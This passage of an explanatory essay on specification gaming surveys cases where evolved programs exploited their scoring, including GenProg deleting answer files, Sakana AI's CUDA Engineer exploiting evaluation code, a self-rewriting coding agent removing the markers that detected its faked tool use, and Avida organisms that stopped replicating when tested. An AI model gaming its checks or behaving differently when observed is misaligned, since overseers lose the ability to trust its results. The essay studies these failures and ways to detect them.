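Cully and colleagues ran 40 million repetitions, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer. The finished map contained about 13,000 gaits and left roughly one cell in six empty.

The team expected to find nothing in the cell where all six feet touch the ground 0 percent of the time. Jeff Clune recalled on the podcast Software Engineering Daily (2018) that they had almost left this cell out, but keeping it in the code was easier. When the first author, Antoine Cully, looked at the data, the cell held a fairly good solution. Cully feared there was a bug and he would have to rerun weeks of experiments. He then played the video and saw the robot flip onto its back and walk on its elbows with its feet in the air.

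Lehman and colleagues give the same order, with the filled cell first and the video second. Clune also co-wrote that account, so the two are not independent, but Cully was a co-author too. Cully's original paper doesn't describe the elbow gait, and its video captions refer only to "more unexpected forms of locomotion".

Splinter's press report *Scientists maimed robots* instead presents the gait as the result of a separate experiment, nicknamed the "Ministry of Silly Walks", in which the robot had to find the fastest way to walk without putting a foot down. It leaves out the researchers' fear of a bug and implies that they set out to look for such a gait, when it came from a corner of a large map that they nearly deleted.

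The "pretty good" speed, in Clune's words, alarmed the team only because they had a definite expectation about that one cell. In most of the map, it would have attracted no attention. An ordinary evolutionary search for the fastest gait would probably have discarded the elbow walker for something quicker, and nobody would have seen it.

Lehman and colleagues rightly class the gait as a legitimate solution that exceeded expectations. The designers wanted a variety of gaits so that the robot could keep moving when its usual ones failed, and a gait that doesn't need feet would help a robot with six damaged feet. The gait also moves the robot a real distance in the simulation, and nothing in the accounts suggests that it depends on faulty physics. This makes it quite different from Krcah's pole, which was scored as jumping although it didn't jump.

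The elbow walk is arguably a loophole. Clune said that the robot had met "the letter of the law", and the researchers had used foot contact to measure how much each leg contributes to a gait. That measure fails for the elbow walker, which moves using its legs but keeps its feet off the ground. The robot also starts each simulation the right way up, and its foot-contact reading is zero only because the measurement ignores the first few tenths of a second. However, the team deliberately ignored that period to measure the settled gait rather than the starting position. Foot contact determines only which cell a gait belongs in and doesn't affect its score, so at worst the elbow walker is a good gait with a misleading label. It might have been awkward to use on the physical robot, which measured its progress with a camera mounted on its back.

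## Evolved programs with perfect scores: the aircraft brake and GenProg

People can watch a video of a walking robot, but there is little to watch when a program calculates brake pressures or sorts a list. Researchers who evolved software had to first become suspicious of its scores or output, and then work through the program or a log to find out what had gone wrong.

### A brake that worked too soon

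In 1997 Robert Feldt, at Chalmers University of Technology, set out to evolve software that brakes landing aircraft. He used genetic programming, an evolutionary algorithm whose candidates are computer programs. He wanted many different programs for the same job, because a system that runs several of them and takes a majority vote can tolerate a fault in one.

*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes the task. An aircraft catches a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the program sets the brake pressure on the drums. It chooses a new pressure every 10 metres, based mainly on the length of cable rolled out and the speed of the drum. The aircraft weigh between 4,000 and 25,000 kilograms and arrive at 30 to 100 metres per second. The program must stop each one within 335 metres without overloading the cable, breaking the aircraft or slowing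 the pilot at more than 2.8 g. *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions* (Feldt, 1998) gives the ideal stopping distance as 275 metres.

The difficulty is that the aircraft differ so much. Stopping a mass m from speed v in a distance d takes an average force of

F = mv² / 2d

A 4,000-kilogram aircraft arriving at 100 metres per second needs about 73 kilonewtons of braking force to stop in 275 metres. The aircraft with the most kinetic energy in the specification needs about 320 kilonewtons. The program isn't given the aircraft's mass, so it has to estimate it from how the aircraft slows down while it is already braking.

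The fitness function added up penalties for broken limits over a set of simulated landings, so a perfect score was zero. Feldt expected the search to need many generations, but Lehman and colleagues write that nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately and braked even heavy bombers very efficiently.

That was the first signal, and it depended on his belief that the problem was hard. If he was right, a mistake was more likely than a brilliant controller. The mistake could be in the evolutionary algorithm, which bred the programs and kept their scores, or in the simulator, which calculated what happened to the aircraft. Nobody could find a bug in the algorithm. This was only weak evidence that it had none, but it was enough reason to check the simulator next, and the fault was there.

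A rough calculation shows how much the belief about difficulty matters. Let f be the chance, before the run, that the simulator has an exploitable fault, and let g be the chance that a sound simulator would give near-perfect scores so early. If evolution always finds the fault when there is one, the odds that a near-perfect score comes from a fault are

f : (1 − f)g

As an invented example, suppose f is 5 percent. For a hard problem, where g might be one in a thousand, the odds are about 53 to 1 that something is broken. For an easy problem, where g might be one half, the odds are about 9.5 to 1 that nothing is broken. The score is the same in both cases, and the odds differ only because the researcher judges the problem's difficulty differently.

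### Zero force or not a number

There are two conflicting accounts of what was wrong with the simulator. In the better-known one, from Lehman and colleagues, the programs commanded a force too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator then sometimes recorded no force on the cable, the hook or the pilot, and so no damage.

For example, a counter with 16 binary digits can hold whole numbers from 0 to 65,535. When a result is larger, the counter drops the extra digits on the left and keeps the remainder after division by 65,536. This is not the simulator's actual format.

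| True force (newtons) | The 16 digits kept | Force recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 65,535 | 1111 1111 1111 1111 | 65,535 |
| 65,536 | 0000 0000 0000 0000 | 0 |
| 70,000 | 0001 0001 0111 0000 | 4,464 |
| 131,072 | 0000 0000 0000 0000 | 0 |

A force of 131,072 newtons would roll over to zero and look the same as no force. The story leaves out how an aircraft could stop with nothing pulling on it. Presumably the simulator used the real force in one place and the rolled-over value in another.

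In the other, much older account, *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms*, Feldt (2002) writes that the programs returned "not-a-number" (NaN) at a particular point in the simulation. Computers use this value for the result of a meaningless calculation, such as zero divided by zero. The simulator did not handle NaN correctly, and the aircraft reached its goal without the program expending any energy.

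The way computers compare NaN with numbers could explain the whole exploit. Checking whether NaN is greater than a number always returns false. If the simulator adds a penalty only when the force is greater than 360,000 newtons, a force of NaN adds no penalty. If it also keeps moving the aircraft only while the speed is greater than zero, a speed of NaN ends the motion at once, and the aircraft appears to have halted. This is a guess, because Feldt does not print the faulty code, but it accounts for both the stopping and the missing damage.

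The 2002 version is probably more accurate. Feldt wrote it about five years after the event, whereas the overflow story appeared after more than twenty, although he co-authored that one too. His published controllers also used floating-point numbers, a format for fractions and very large values, and these do not roll over. A floating-point result that is too large becomes "infinity". Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN, so an overflow may well have produced the NaN, which would explain why the later story mentions one. The setting also seems to have changed, from a runway in Feldt's 1998 papers to an aircraft carrier in the later account.

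The two accounts of the discovery complement each other. Feldt recalls that it was "clearly evident" something was not right, because every program in the population soon used the exploit. He does not mention checking the evolutionary algorithm first, but he does explain how the fault was found, which the later account does not. Tracing one simulated landing made it easy to spot. He then fixed it, reviewed the simulator again for similar faults and restarted the experiment.

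The takeover would have been quick. Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, gives the settings of the published runs: 1,000 programs, with parents chosen by tournaments of five. In a tournament, the algorithm picks five programs at random and the best of them becomes a parent. A program with a perfect score wins every tournament it enters, so if a fraction p of the population has the exploit, the fraction among the next parents is

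p′ = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

If one program in 1,000 starts with the exploit, this gives shares of 0.5, 2.5, 12, 46 and 96 percent in successive generations. Mutation and recombination would slow the spread a little, but an exploit that appeared early would still fill the population within perhaps ten of the 200 generations. Anyone looking at the scores would then think that every program had solved a supposedly hard problem.

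It also made sense to read a trace of a landing rather than the program itself. The evolved programs were trees of arithmetic operations with about 100 parts on average and up to 459, and Feldt calls such programs generally difficult for humans to read. An aircraft that slows evenly from 100 metres per second and stops after 275 metres takes 5.5 seconds, or 88 of the simulator's time steps, and a run of NaNs or zeros is easy to spot in a list of 88 forces and speeds.

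### What an honest score looked like

Feldt was right about the difficulty. For his 1998 results, he tested 80 programs, each the best from its own run, on 10,000 landings. On average, they succeeded in 87 percent of the landings. The best program failed 392 times and the worst 3,609, and on 22 of the landings all but one of the 80 failed. His doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), concludes that the task was too hard for the evolutionary algorithm.

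These figures also show how lucky he was that the exploit was so effective. If a fault had let programs score only 90 percent, they would have been a little above the eventual average and well below the eventual best, so their scores would not have seemed too good to be true. Nor would the scores have seemed suspicious if the fault had affected only some landings, or had appeared late in a run, after programs had already become fairly good without exploiting it.

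Feldt later found that none of 400 evolved controllers ever exceeded the limit on the force in the cable, and he suggested that a weaker and cheaper cable might do. The result could also have meant that the check did not work, as had apparently happened with NaN, but it is more likely that the limit was generous. The most energetic landing needs an average force of 320 kilonewtons, and if the two sides of the cable share the load, each carries about 160 on average, well below the limit of 360.

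Feldt observes that few researchers mention such experiences in their final papers. He quotes Peter Bentley, another researcher in evolutionary computation, who wrote that the bugs "are never reported in any publication". Feldt reported this episode because he had found a use for it. Evolution had been so good at finding faults in a simulator he had not meant to test that he thought it might also be used deliberately to find faults in other software, and his 2002 report describes a tool for doing that.

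### GenProg and the tests it passed

With GenProg, a perfect score was the normal result of a successful run. GenProg is a program that repairs other programs by evolving patches for them, and its developers first described it in 2009. Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer, in *Current Challenges in Automatic Software Repair*, explain how it works. A user supplies a faulty program, at least one test that it fails because of the bug, and some tests that it passes. Each candidate patch is a list of edits that delete, insert or replace statements, and any new statements come from elsewhere in the same program. GenProg applies the patch, runs the tests and calculates the fitness:

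F = w₁p + w₂n

Here p is the number of originally passing tests that the program still passes, and n is the number of originally failing tests that it now passes. w₂ is usually the larger of the two weights, which favours patches that address the bug. A patch that does not compile scores zero. The search ends when a patch passes every test.

One of the first programs GenProg was used on was nullhttpd, a small web server. An attacker could crash it or take it over by sending a POST request, which submits data to a site, with a negative number for the length of the data. In the slides for a conference talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013) recalls five tests of ordinary behaviour, such as fetching the home page, and one test for the attack. With hypothetical weights of 1 for each ordinary test and 10 for the attack test, four versions of the server would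 score as follows.

| Version of the server | Ordinary tests passed | Attack test passed | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Ignores every request | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| POST requests removed | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| Checks the length first | 5 | 1 | 15 |

A server that does nothing scores twice as high as the original because it does not crash. The search will use it to produce new variants, but will not stop there. The last two versions both get perfect scores. GenProg removed the server's ability to handle POST requests, which blocks attacks that use them. Weimer adds that a sixth test was enough to produce a high-quality repair.

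Nobody could have distinguished the two patches by fitness alone. Feldt's reasoning does not help either, because users of a repair tool hope for a perfect score and often get one. In the earlier calculation, g is therefore high, so a perfect score is weak evidence of a fault. To find a fault, somebody has to read the patch or use the repaired program.

GenProg's repaired programs are at least easier to read than Feldt's controllers, because human programmers wrote most of the code. Le Goues and colleagues report that half the patches for GenProg's largest set of real bugs were no more than 25 lines long. A web programmer would quickly become suspicious of a patch that deletes the whole block for POST requests.

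### An empty list, a sleeping program and a crash

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked that the output was in order, meaning that no number was larger than the one after it:

a₁ ≤ a₂ ≤ … ≤ aₙ

GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. An empty list contains no pair of numbers in the wrong order, so it passes. A list with one number or the list 7, 7, 7 would also pass, whatever the input. To rule these out, a test must also check that the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input, a requirement so obvious to human programmers that they can easily forget to test it.

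Another exploit got around a limit on processor time. Evolved programs often run forever, so the researchers stopped any program that used too much processor time. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses almost none. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them.

Weimer describes a subtler case from the programming language PHP, where GenProg made the program crash every time and the tests recorded a pass. This happened because PHP's test software and GenProg's own interpreted a program's exit status differently. On Unix, this status is the program's exit code multiplied by 256, plus the number of any signal that killed it. An illegal memory access is signal 11, so a program that crashes this way has a status of at least 11. Dividing the status by 256 and ignoring the remainder extracts the exit code, which in this case is 0, the code for success. Weimer blames "mis-communicated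 bit shifting" without giving the details, but this is the most likely form of the mistake.

Weimer lists the exploits as lessons, each with a test and GenProg's unwanted fix, and Lehman and colleagues retell two of them, but neither account records how anyone first noticed them. Anyone who ran the repaired sorting program once would have got nothing back, which may have revealed the problem. A program that sleeps forever would hold up the whole experiment, so the researchers may have noticed the stalled run before they looked at any score.

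According to the slides, some of GenProg's programs emailed the developers so often that Amazon, whose computers the team was renting, warned that it thought they were spammers. It is unclear whether the emails raised any program's fitness, so this may have been a side effect rather than an exploit.

### Perfect scores for everyone

Lehman and colleagues do describe how the researchers discovered the deleted answer files. The fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores. The researchers inspected these programs by hand and found that they were still clearly broken. One of them had deleted the answer files when it ran. With nothing to compare against, the test function gave a perfect score to that program and to all the others.

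The search was meant to produce perfect scores, but it was strange that so many programs achieved one at once. A real repair or an ordinary exploit has to spread through the population by copying. With tournaments of five, as in Feldt's runs, it would take about four generations to spread from one program in 1,000 to nearly half of them. But when one program deletes a shared file, every program tested afterwards benefits, including unrelated programs that have not changed. A sudden jump in scores across the whole population therefore points to something the programs share, usually the test equipment.

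If the researchers had picked one of the programs with perfect scores at random and read it, they would most likely have found an ordinary broken program with no trick in it. To explain the score, they had to examine the test function and the missing files.

Weimer's slides give a slightly different version, in which GenProg deletes the trusted output and also outputs nothing. This suggests that the test found no difference because both outputs were missing, so a program that still produced output would presumably have failed. In the later account, which Weimer co-authored, every program benefits from the deletion, so the test must have treated a missing file as a pass. The two accounts may describe different experiments, or one may be simplified.

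### Submitting a worthless program

Weimer therefore suggests asking, before using a test, whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes can pass it. He gives two examples of bad tests, both of which an empty program passes. One accepts any program that finishes within ten seconds, and the other accepts any program whose output does not contain a certain forbidden phrase.

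This avoids the main weakness of Feldt's approach, which required knowing roughly how good a legitimate controller could be. For a new problem, often nobody knows that. An empty program should score badly on any problem, so if it scores well, the test is faulty, and researchers can discover this before they run evolution. An empty list would have immediately revealed the flaw in the sorting test, and a controller that always returned NaN would probably have revealed the one in the aircraft simulator, if anyone had thought to try it.

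The check covers only the kinds of worthlessness that somebody has thought of, and probably nobody would think beforehand of a program that deletes the answer files. Weimer also describes a routine check at the start of a GenProg run that the original program compiles, passes the ordinary tests and fails the tests for the bug. He reports that this caught a large fraction of the team's early difficulties in reproducing bugs. It would not have caught the removal of POST requests, because the original program met all three conditions and the problem was a missing test.

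### Language models that write the variations

In more recent systems, a language model proposes the changes that random mutation used to supply. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolved code for graphics chips and appeared to make common operations 10 to 100 times faster. Within days, a user on X called main_horse reran one piece of code that was advertised as 150 times faster than the original and found that it was about three times slower. Sakana AI credited the user and acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in a number of cases let it avoid the check for correct answers. As with the aircraft brake, people who knew the field had a good idea of how much improvement was possible, but this time the suspicious readers were outside the team and could test the results only because the company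 had published the code.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana AI and academic colleagues presented in May 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own software. The researchers tried to train it not to pretend that it had used tools, such as by claiming to have run tests that it had not run. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring code used to detect the pretence. The system archives every version, so the researchers could trace the change responsible. Such changes can also be traced in GenProg's patches.

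Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from May 2025, searches for programs that solve mathematical and engineering problems. The mathematician Terence Tao and three co-authors tried it on dozens of mathematical problems and reported in November 2025 that it was good at exploiting loosely written scoring code, such as code that tolerated small numerical errors. They recommend scoring with exact arithmetic where possible, or with cautious bounds on the error. Exact arithmetic would also have closed Feldt's loophole, because dividing by zero would have stopped the program with an error instead of returning NaN.

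## Networks, lenses and rock layers exposed by reading the solution

Feldt grew suspicious of his aircraft brake because its scores were too good. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune hoped for high scores when they evolved neural networks to tell food from poison, but they grew suspicious because the networks themselves looked wrong.

### Networks that ignored the mushrooms

The three researchers were studying catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the published version of the experiment. A simulated animal meets items such as apples and mushrooms one at a time and decides whether to eat each one. Eight of its network's ten inputs identify the item, one signals a reward after the animal eats food, and one signals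 a punishment after it eats poison. The animal eats if the network's single output is above zero. The researchers kept changing which items were poisonous, so evolution could not build the answers into the network and each animal had to learn them by tasting.

Lehman and colleagues describe what must have been an earlier version of the experiment. Some high-scoring networks had almost no connections or internal neurons and ignored most of their input. A network cannot learn that mushrooms are poisonous if nothing connects the mushroom input to the output, so these networks had to be getting the answer another way. A closer analysis showed that food and poison always alternated, and the networks had evolved to treat each item as the opposite of the last.

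That rule needs hardly any wiring. Let r be 1 if the animal has just received a reward and 0 if it has not. The animal eats when

1 − 2r > 0

so one connection from the reward input, plus a constant push towards eating, would be enough. Over six items it works as follows.

| Item | Reward just before? | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Food | No | Eat | Reward |
| 2. Poison | Yes | Ignore | Nothing |
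| 3. Food | No | Eat | Reward |
| 4. Poison | Yes | Ignore | Nothing |
| 5. Food | No | Eat | Reward |
| 6. Poison | Yes | Ignore | Nothing |

If the sequence starts with poison, the animal eats it, gets no reward, eats the food that follows, and makes no mistakes after that. The published lifetime has 120 items, so that would be one error in 120. The rule also made the experiment useless for studying forgetting, because an animal that never learns which items are poisonous has nothing to forget.

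The researchers fixed this by presenting the items in random order. If the order is food, food, poison, poison, food, poison, the same rule gets only the first, fifth and sixth items right. In the published version, an animal meets two foods and two poisons each day in random order. Averaged over every possible order, the rule is right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an animal that eats everything. The published networks had median scores of 78 or 94 percent, depending on how the researchers evolved them.

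Lehman and colleagues do not say why anyone looked at the wiring, but the study was about network structure. Ellefsen and his co-authors counted connections and drew diagrams of the final networks, so a nearly empty one would have stood out. They also penalised connections in half of their main experiment. The penalised networks ended up with a median of 35.5 connections, against 82 without the penalty. If the penalty was already in use when the exploit appeared, it would have removed the connections the exploit did not need. Without the penalty, the same rule could have been one part of an ordinary-looking network with 80 other connections.

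### A lens system 23 metres long

In 1990, the organisers of an international lens design conference set a puzzle called the monochromatic quartet. Entrants had to arrange four lenses of ordinary glass to focus light of a single colour, with a combined focal length of 100 millimetres. The score was the average blur for light arriving from three angles:

B = (b₀ + b₁₀.₅ + b₁₅) / 3

Here b_θ is the size of the blurred spot made by a point of light arriving at θ degrees. *Lens System Design and Re-Engineering with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Beaulieu, Gagné and Parizeau, 2002) reprints the rules, which required each lens to be at least 2 millimetres thick but set no upper limit on size. The 11 best entries fell into two families, and the organisers concluded that these were probably the best designs possible.

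An evolutionary algorithm designed a lens system with a blur of 0.00167 millimetres, 23 percent smaller than that of the best human entry, according to Gagné's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmes évolutionnaires appliqués à la reconnaissance des formes* (2005). The system was more than 23 metres long, and its first lens was far out of proportion to the others. Gagné calls the design rather eccentric but notes that it met every specification.

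Lehman and colleagues write that one lens was over 20 metres thick, which agrees with the thesis. They also write that the design won by a factor of two, but the thesis and the 2007 slides by Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues, *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies*, both give 23 percent. The larger figure probably comes from a different lens problem that the same team worked on.

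There is no record of who first noticed the length. Gagné looked at the design closely enough to describe it, and thanks Simon Thibault, a professional optical designer, for helping to validate the results. Even without training in optics, most people would doubt a 23-metre lens system with the focal length of a camera lens, but they would have to read the dimensions, because the design software scales each drawing to fit the page. The slides label the best human design with a scale of 0.54 and the evolved one with 0.0073. At those scales, the drawings of a 36-centimetre system and a 23-metre system are both less than 20 centimetres long.

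The extra length was apparently unnecessary. In their 2002 search, Beaulieu and colleagues capped every thickness and gap at 25 centimetres. Their best design was about 59 centimetres long and beat the best human entry by 34 percent, though the comparison is rough because they measured the blur with different software.

The long lens system is a weak example of specification gaming because the organisers got what they had asked for. They had stated that there was no upper limit, and they wanted the least blur, not a lens to manufacture. An engineer who wanted a usable lens could fairly complain. *Monochromatic quartet explained* (1992), a conference paper about a solution to the puzzle, acknowledges that its design was not practical either, and says the problem did not require it to be.

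The team's other lens problem was a real job for a client, with a length limit of 44 millimetres. The evolved design met every specification and had roughly half the blur of the one by human experts. Thibault, Gagné and colleagues (2005), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design*, noticed that two of its lenses were quite thick and that it bent the light less smoothly. They then simulated 20 copies of each design with ordinary manufacturing errors, which increased the blur by an average of 300 percent for the human design and 850 percent for the evolved one, wiping out its advantage. The evolutionary search had not taken manufacturing into account. Unlike the 23-metre lens system, this design had no flaw that a layperson could see. Thibault and colleagues write that even a professional judges the shape of a lens partly by "personal feeling".

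### Carbon atoms at a single point

William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find a new structure like the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, which the fitness function used to calculate each arrangement's energy. According to Lehman and colleagues, who give the only known account, the search put all the atoms at the same point.

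They do not say which model the physicists used, but one common formula for the energy of two atoms at a distance r shows how this could happen:

E(r) = A e^(−Br) − C/r⁶

The first term represents repulsion and the second attraction. As r shrinks to zero, the repulsion rises only as far as A, while the attraction grows without limit, so the energy falls towards minus infinity. An energy barrier keeps atoms at normal distances from getting this close. Physicists who start with realistic spacings may never come across the problem, and can reasonably regard the model as well tested. An evolutionary algorithm that moves atoms at random can jump over the barrier, and if it puts 60 atoms at one point, the energy of all 1,770 pairs falls towards minus infinity.

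Low energy was the aim, so it would not have aroused suspicion. To spot the error, somebody had to look at the atoms' positions, but needed to know only that two atoms cannot be in the same place. Lehman and colleagues do not say whether Punch's team or the physicists noticed it first. The physicists were irritated and asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and the team asked why the model had not ruled this out. The physicists patched the model, but the next search broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

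### Rock layers that only an expert could reject

Marc Schoenauer's team used evolution to work out the structure of the ground from the echoes of controlled explosions. An echo from a buried layer takes longer to reach a more distant receiver. A model of the ground predicts these delays, and if it is right, the recorded echoes line up once the delays are subtracted. One standard measure of how well they line up is semblance:

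S = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N)² / N(a₁² + a₂² + … + a_N²)

where a_i is the strength of the signal at receiver i after the correction. Four receivers with signals of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give a semblance of 1. Signals of 3, 1, 2 and 2 give 0.89, and signals of 2, −2, 2 and −2 give zero. Lehman and colleagues say only that the team used a standard criterion based on how waves align, which may have been this one. A measure of this kind gives a high score to any model that lines up the echoes, even if no geological process could have produced it.

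The layouts showed chaotic piles of many-sided rocks. The team was delighted with their scores, but an expert who examined them said they could not be a solution for "anyone having even the smallest experience in seismic data". To most people, a cross-section of jumbled rocks probably looks no stranger than one of neat layers, so of these designs, this is the one whose rejection most clearly depended on who looked at it.

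In *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification*, Schoenauer and Sebag conclude that experts rely on common-sense assumptions that must be spelled out for the algorithm. A conventional method that describes the ground as a few smooth layers cannot propose a pile of rocks, so its users never have to forbid one. Evolution can search a much wider range of descriptions, and Schoenauer and Sebag point out that this range certainly contains better solutions but is harder to search. Singh, Duquet and colleagues (2008) describe a later system in *Automatic wave-equation migration velocity inversion using multiobjective evolutionary algorithms*. They kept semblance as one of the objectives and built some of the missing knowledge into the search, for example by assuming that waves travel faster at greater depth and that their speed changes only slowly along a layer.

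### A multiplexer that looked too small

Sometimes a solution that looks like a cheat turns out to be correct. Babak Hodjat was using the multiplexer problem to test EC-Star, a system for running evolution on many computers. A multiplexer is a switch whose address inputs select which of its data inputs to pass on. Evolution produced solutions that seemed to the experimenters to have too few rules to do this correctly. They suspected an exploit and ran a solution on every possible case, expecting to expose a bug in the fitness calculation, but it got every case right.

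This confused them until they read the code carefully. The software that ran the rules evaluated them in a particular order, and the evolved solution relied on that order. The smallest multiplexer, with one address input a and two data inputs d₀ and d₁, shows how this saves rules. If the order does not matter, it needs four rules, one for each combination of address and selected value. If the software stops at the first rule that applies, three are enough:

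1. If a = 0 and d₀ = 1, output 1.
2. If a = 1 and d₁ = 1, output 1.
3. Otherwise, output 0.

The third rule has no written conditions, but the software reaches it only when the first two do not apply. With eight data inputs, the same trick reduces 16 rules to 9. Lehman and colleagues do not give the size of Hodjat's multiplexer or its rules, so these numbers only illustrate the principle.

The experimenters had good reason to be suspicious, but they based their suspicion on a wrong estimate of how many rules the task required. The case against the mushroom networks was stronger, because an output cannot depend on an input that is not connected to it.

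An exhaustive test could show whether the solution is correct, because a multiplexer's only task is to give the right output for each input. A solution that passes does what the designer intended as well as satisfying the fitness function, provided the test does not share the bug it is meant to find. The evolved solution still works only on software that evaluates rules in the same order. Lehman and colleagues compare it to Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, which depended on peculiarities of one chip.

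Few tasks allow such a test. A multiplexer with k address inputs has 2^k data inputs, so the number of cases is

2^(k + 2^k)

There are 2,048 cases for three address inputs, about a million for four, and about 10²¹ for six. Testing every case for six would take some 37 million years at a million cases a second. Feldt's aircraft could have any mass and speed within a range, so nobody could have tried every landing.

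The tester also has to know which conditions to vary. Three foods and three poisons can appear in 20 different orders, only two of which alternate. If the items had kept alternating, the mushroom networks would have passed even a test that covered every way of assigning the items as food or poison.

### How much was luck

These people were all likely to examine the solution, because it was what they wanted. The physicists were looking for a structure, the geophysical search was meant to produce a map of the ground, and a lens design is a list of curvatures and thicknesses. Ellefsen and his co-authors were studying networks. Someone who trains a game agent, by contrast, usually wants the score and has little reason to examine the network.

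People also tend to read the highest-scoring solutions first, and an effective exploit puts a solution near the top. They would be much less likely to inspect an exploit that earned only a middling score.

The researchers were also lucky that the solutions were readable. The published food-and-poison networks could have at most 150 connections, and Gagné's algorithm described each lens system with 15 numbers. A person can read either in an afternoon. Nobody could have found the *Q\*bert* exploit by reading the 1.7 million parameters of the Freiburg network.

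It was also partly luck that a seismic expert looked at the solution. Schoenauer's team had a high score from a standard measure and no reason of their own to doubt it, so without the expert they might well have published the piles of rocks as a success.

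## Avida organisms that stopped replicating when tested

Reading a solution or rerunning it under new conditions exposes an exploit only if the solution behaves the same way when examined as it does otherwise. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, evolved programs that behaved differently when he tested them.

### Programs that copy themselves

Ofria was using Avida, software that keeps a population of small programs, called digital organisms, in a computer's memory. Each organism is a list of instructions, including the ones it needs to copy itself. Copies sometimes contain mutations, such as a changed instruction or a duplicated sequence of instructions. The organisms compete for processor time. As in nature, those that copy themselves fastest become more common, without a fitness function to score them.

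Avida gives an organism numbers and runs it faster if it outputs the correct result of a logic task. One of the harder tasks is to compare two binary numbers digit by digit and record which digits match. According to Discover (2005), the shortest program that Ofria could write for this had 19 lines. Organisms evolved the ability to do this task in 23 of 50 runs, but never when the researchers removed the rewards for simpler tasks.

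Avida-ED's *Avida ED LabBook*, a manual for the teaching version, defines fitness as

fitness = energy acquisition rate / offspring cost

which is the rate at which an organism produces offspring. Suppose an organism runs 100 instructions per unit of time and needs 400 to make a copy. It produces one offspring every four units. If a new task doubles its speed, it produces one every two units. Cutting the cost of a copy to 200 instructions would have the same effect.

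### Why Ofria wanted to block faster mutants

Ofria was studying how organisms evolve when mutations are very frequent. In these conditions, a slower replicator can outcompete a faster one if mutations harm it less, because fewer of its offspring are defective.

In a simplified model, an organism replicates at rate w, each instruction has a chance μ of mutating, and a mutation in any of k essential instructions is fatal. The rate at which it produces working offspring is then

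w(1 − μ)^k

Suppose a fast organism has w = 1.5 and k = 80, and a slow one has w = 1 and k = 40. At a mutation rate of 0.5 percent per instruction, the fast organism is ahead, 1.00 to 0.82. At 1 percent the two are nearly equal, and at 2 percent the slow organism is ahead, 0.45 to 0.30.

Ofria and his colleagues found this effect in a 2001 study and called it "survival of the flattest". According to Caltech, they evolved 40 pairs of organisms, with one member of each pair at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the organism evolved at the lower rate replicated about 1.5 times as fast as its partner. The researchers then made the partners in these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. As the rate rose, the advantage switched to the slower organism in all 12 pairs.

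A population that copes better with mutations over time may have become more robust (a fall in the model's k) or may just be replicating faster (a rise in w). Ofria wanted to study robustness on its own, so he tried to stop w from rising.

According to Lehman and colleagues, Ofria set Avida to pause whenever a mutation occurred and run the mutant in an isolated test environment to measure its replication rate. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise, the mutant stayed in the population. Ofria expected this to stop replication rates from improving.

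### Flat, then rising

At first they did not. Then they started to rise, which was the first signal that something was wrong.

After a period of "surprise and confusion", Ofria discovered that he was giving the organisms the same inputs in every test, whereas the inputs in the main population varied. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop replicating when they received them. Neither Lehman and colleagues nor Discover explains how he discovered this. He could have reread his code, or run some of the organisms in the test environment and watched what they did.

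With invented replication rates, and a parent that replicates at a rate of 1, the test would have treated three mutants as follows.

| Mutant | Rate in the test | Result | Rate in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faster than its parent | 1 | Stays | 1 |
| Always twice as fast | 2 | Deleted | None |
| Twice as fast, but stops on the test inputs | 0 | Stays | 2 |

The test's results gave no sign of a problem. The test deleted every mutant that it measured as faster and kept the rest, as Ofria had programmed it to do. Retesting the third mutant would have given zero again. The evidence came from separate measurements of replication rates in the main population, which Ofria was presumably taking only because he wanted those rates to stay constant.

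Even that measurement would have lagged behind the problem, so a flat line on Ofria's graph did not mean that the test was working. Suppose one organism in a population of 4,000 gets through the test and replicates twice as fast as the others. The ratio of its descendants to the rest doubles each time the others reproduce. After eight generations, its descendants make up only about 6 percent of the population and have raised the average replication rate by about the same percentage. By the twelfth generation, they make up about half the population, and the average rate has risen by about 50 percent.

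To "recognise" the test, the organisms only needed code that responded differently to different numbers. One guess is that random mutations produced some task-performing code that worked on most numbers but happened to fail on the ones in the test. Those mutants would have passed by luck and then multiplied. Later mutations could have sharpened the difference between how the organisms behaved in the test and in the population.

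### Differences between the accounts

Lehman and colleagues write that the organisms appeared not to replicate at all in the test, "playing dead" as if in front of a predator. Discover, which interviewed Ofria, also uses the phrase "play dead" but reports that they stopped processing numbers. Either behaviour would have let an organism pass the test, but one that only stopped processing numbers would lose its extra speed and could still copy itself.

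The difference affects how easily someone could have detected the organisms from the records. Fatal mutations are common, so a mutant that did not replicate in the test would have looked like one more failure. But a dead mutant should have no descendants, so comparing the test results with the list of births would have revealed apparently dead organisms with many descendants. If the organisms had only stopped processing numbers, the records would not have contained this contradiction.

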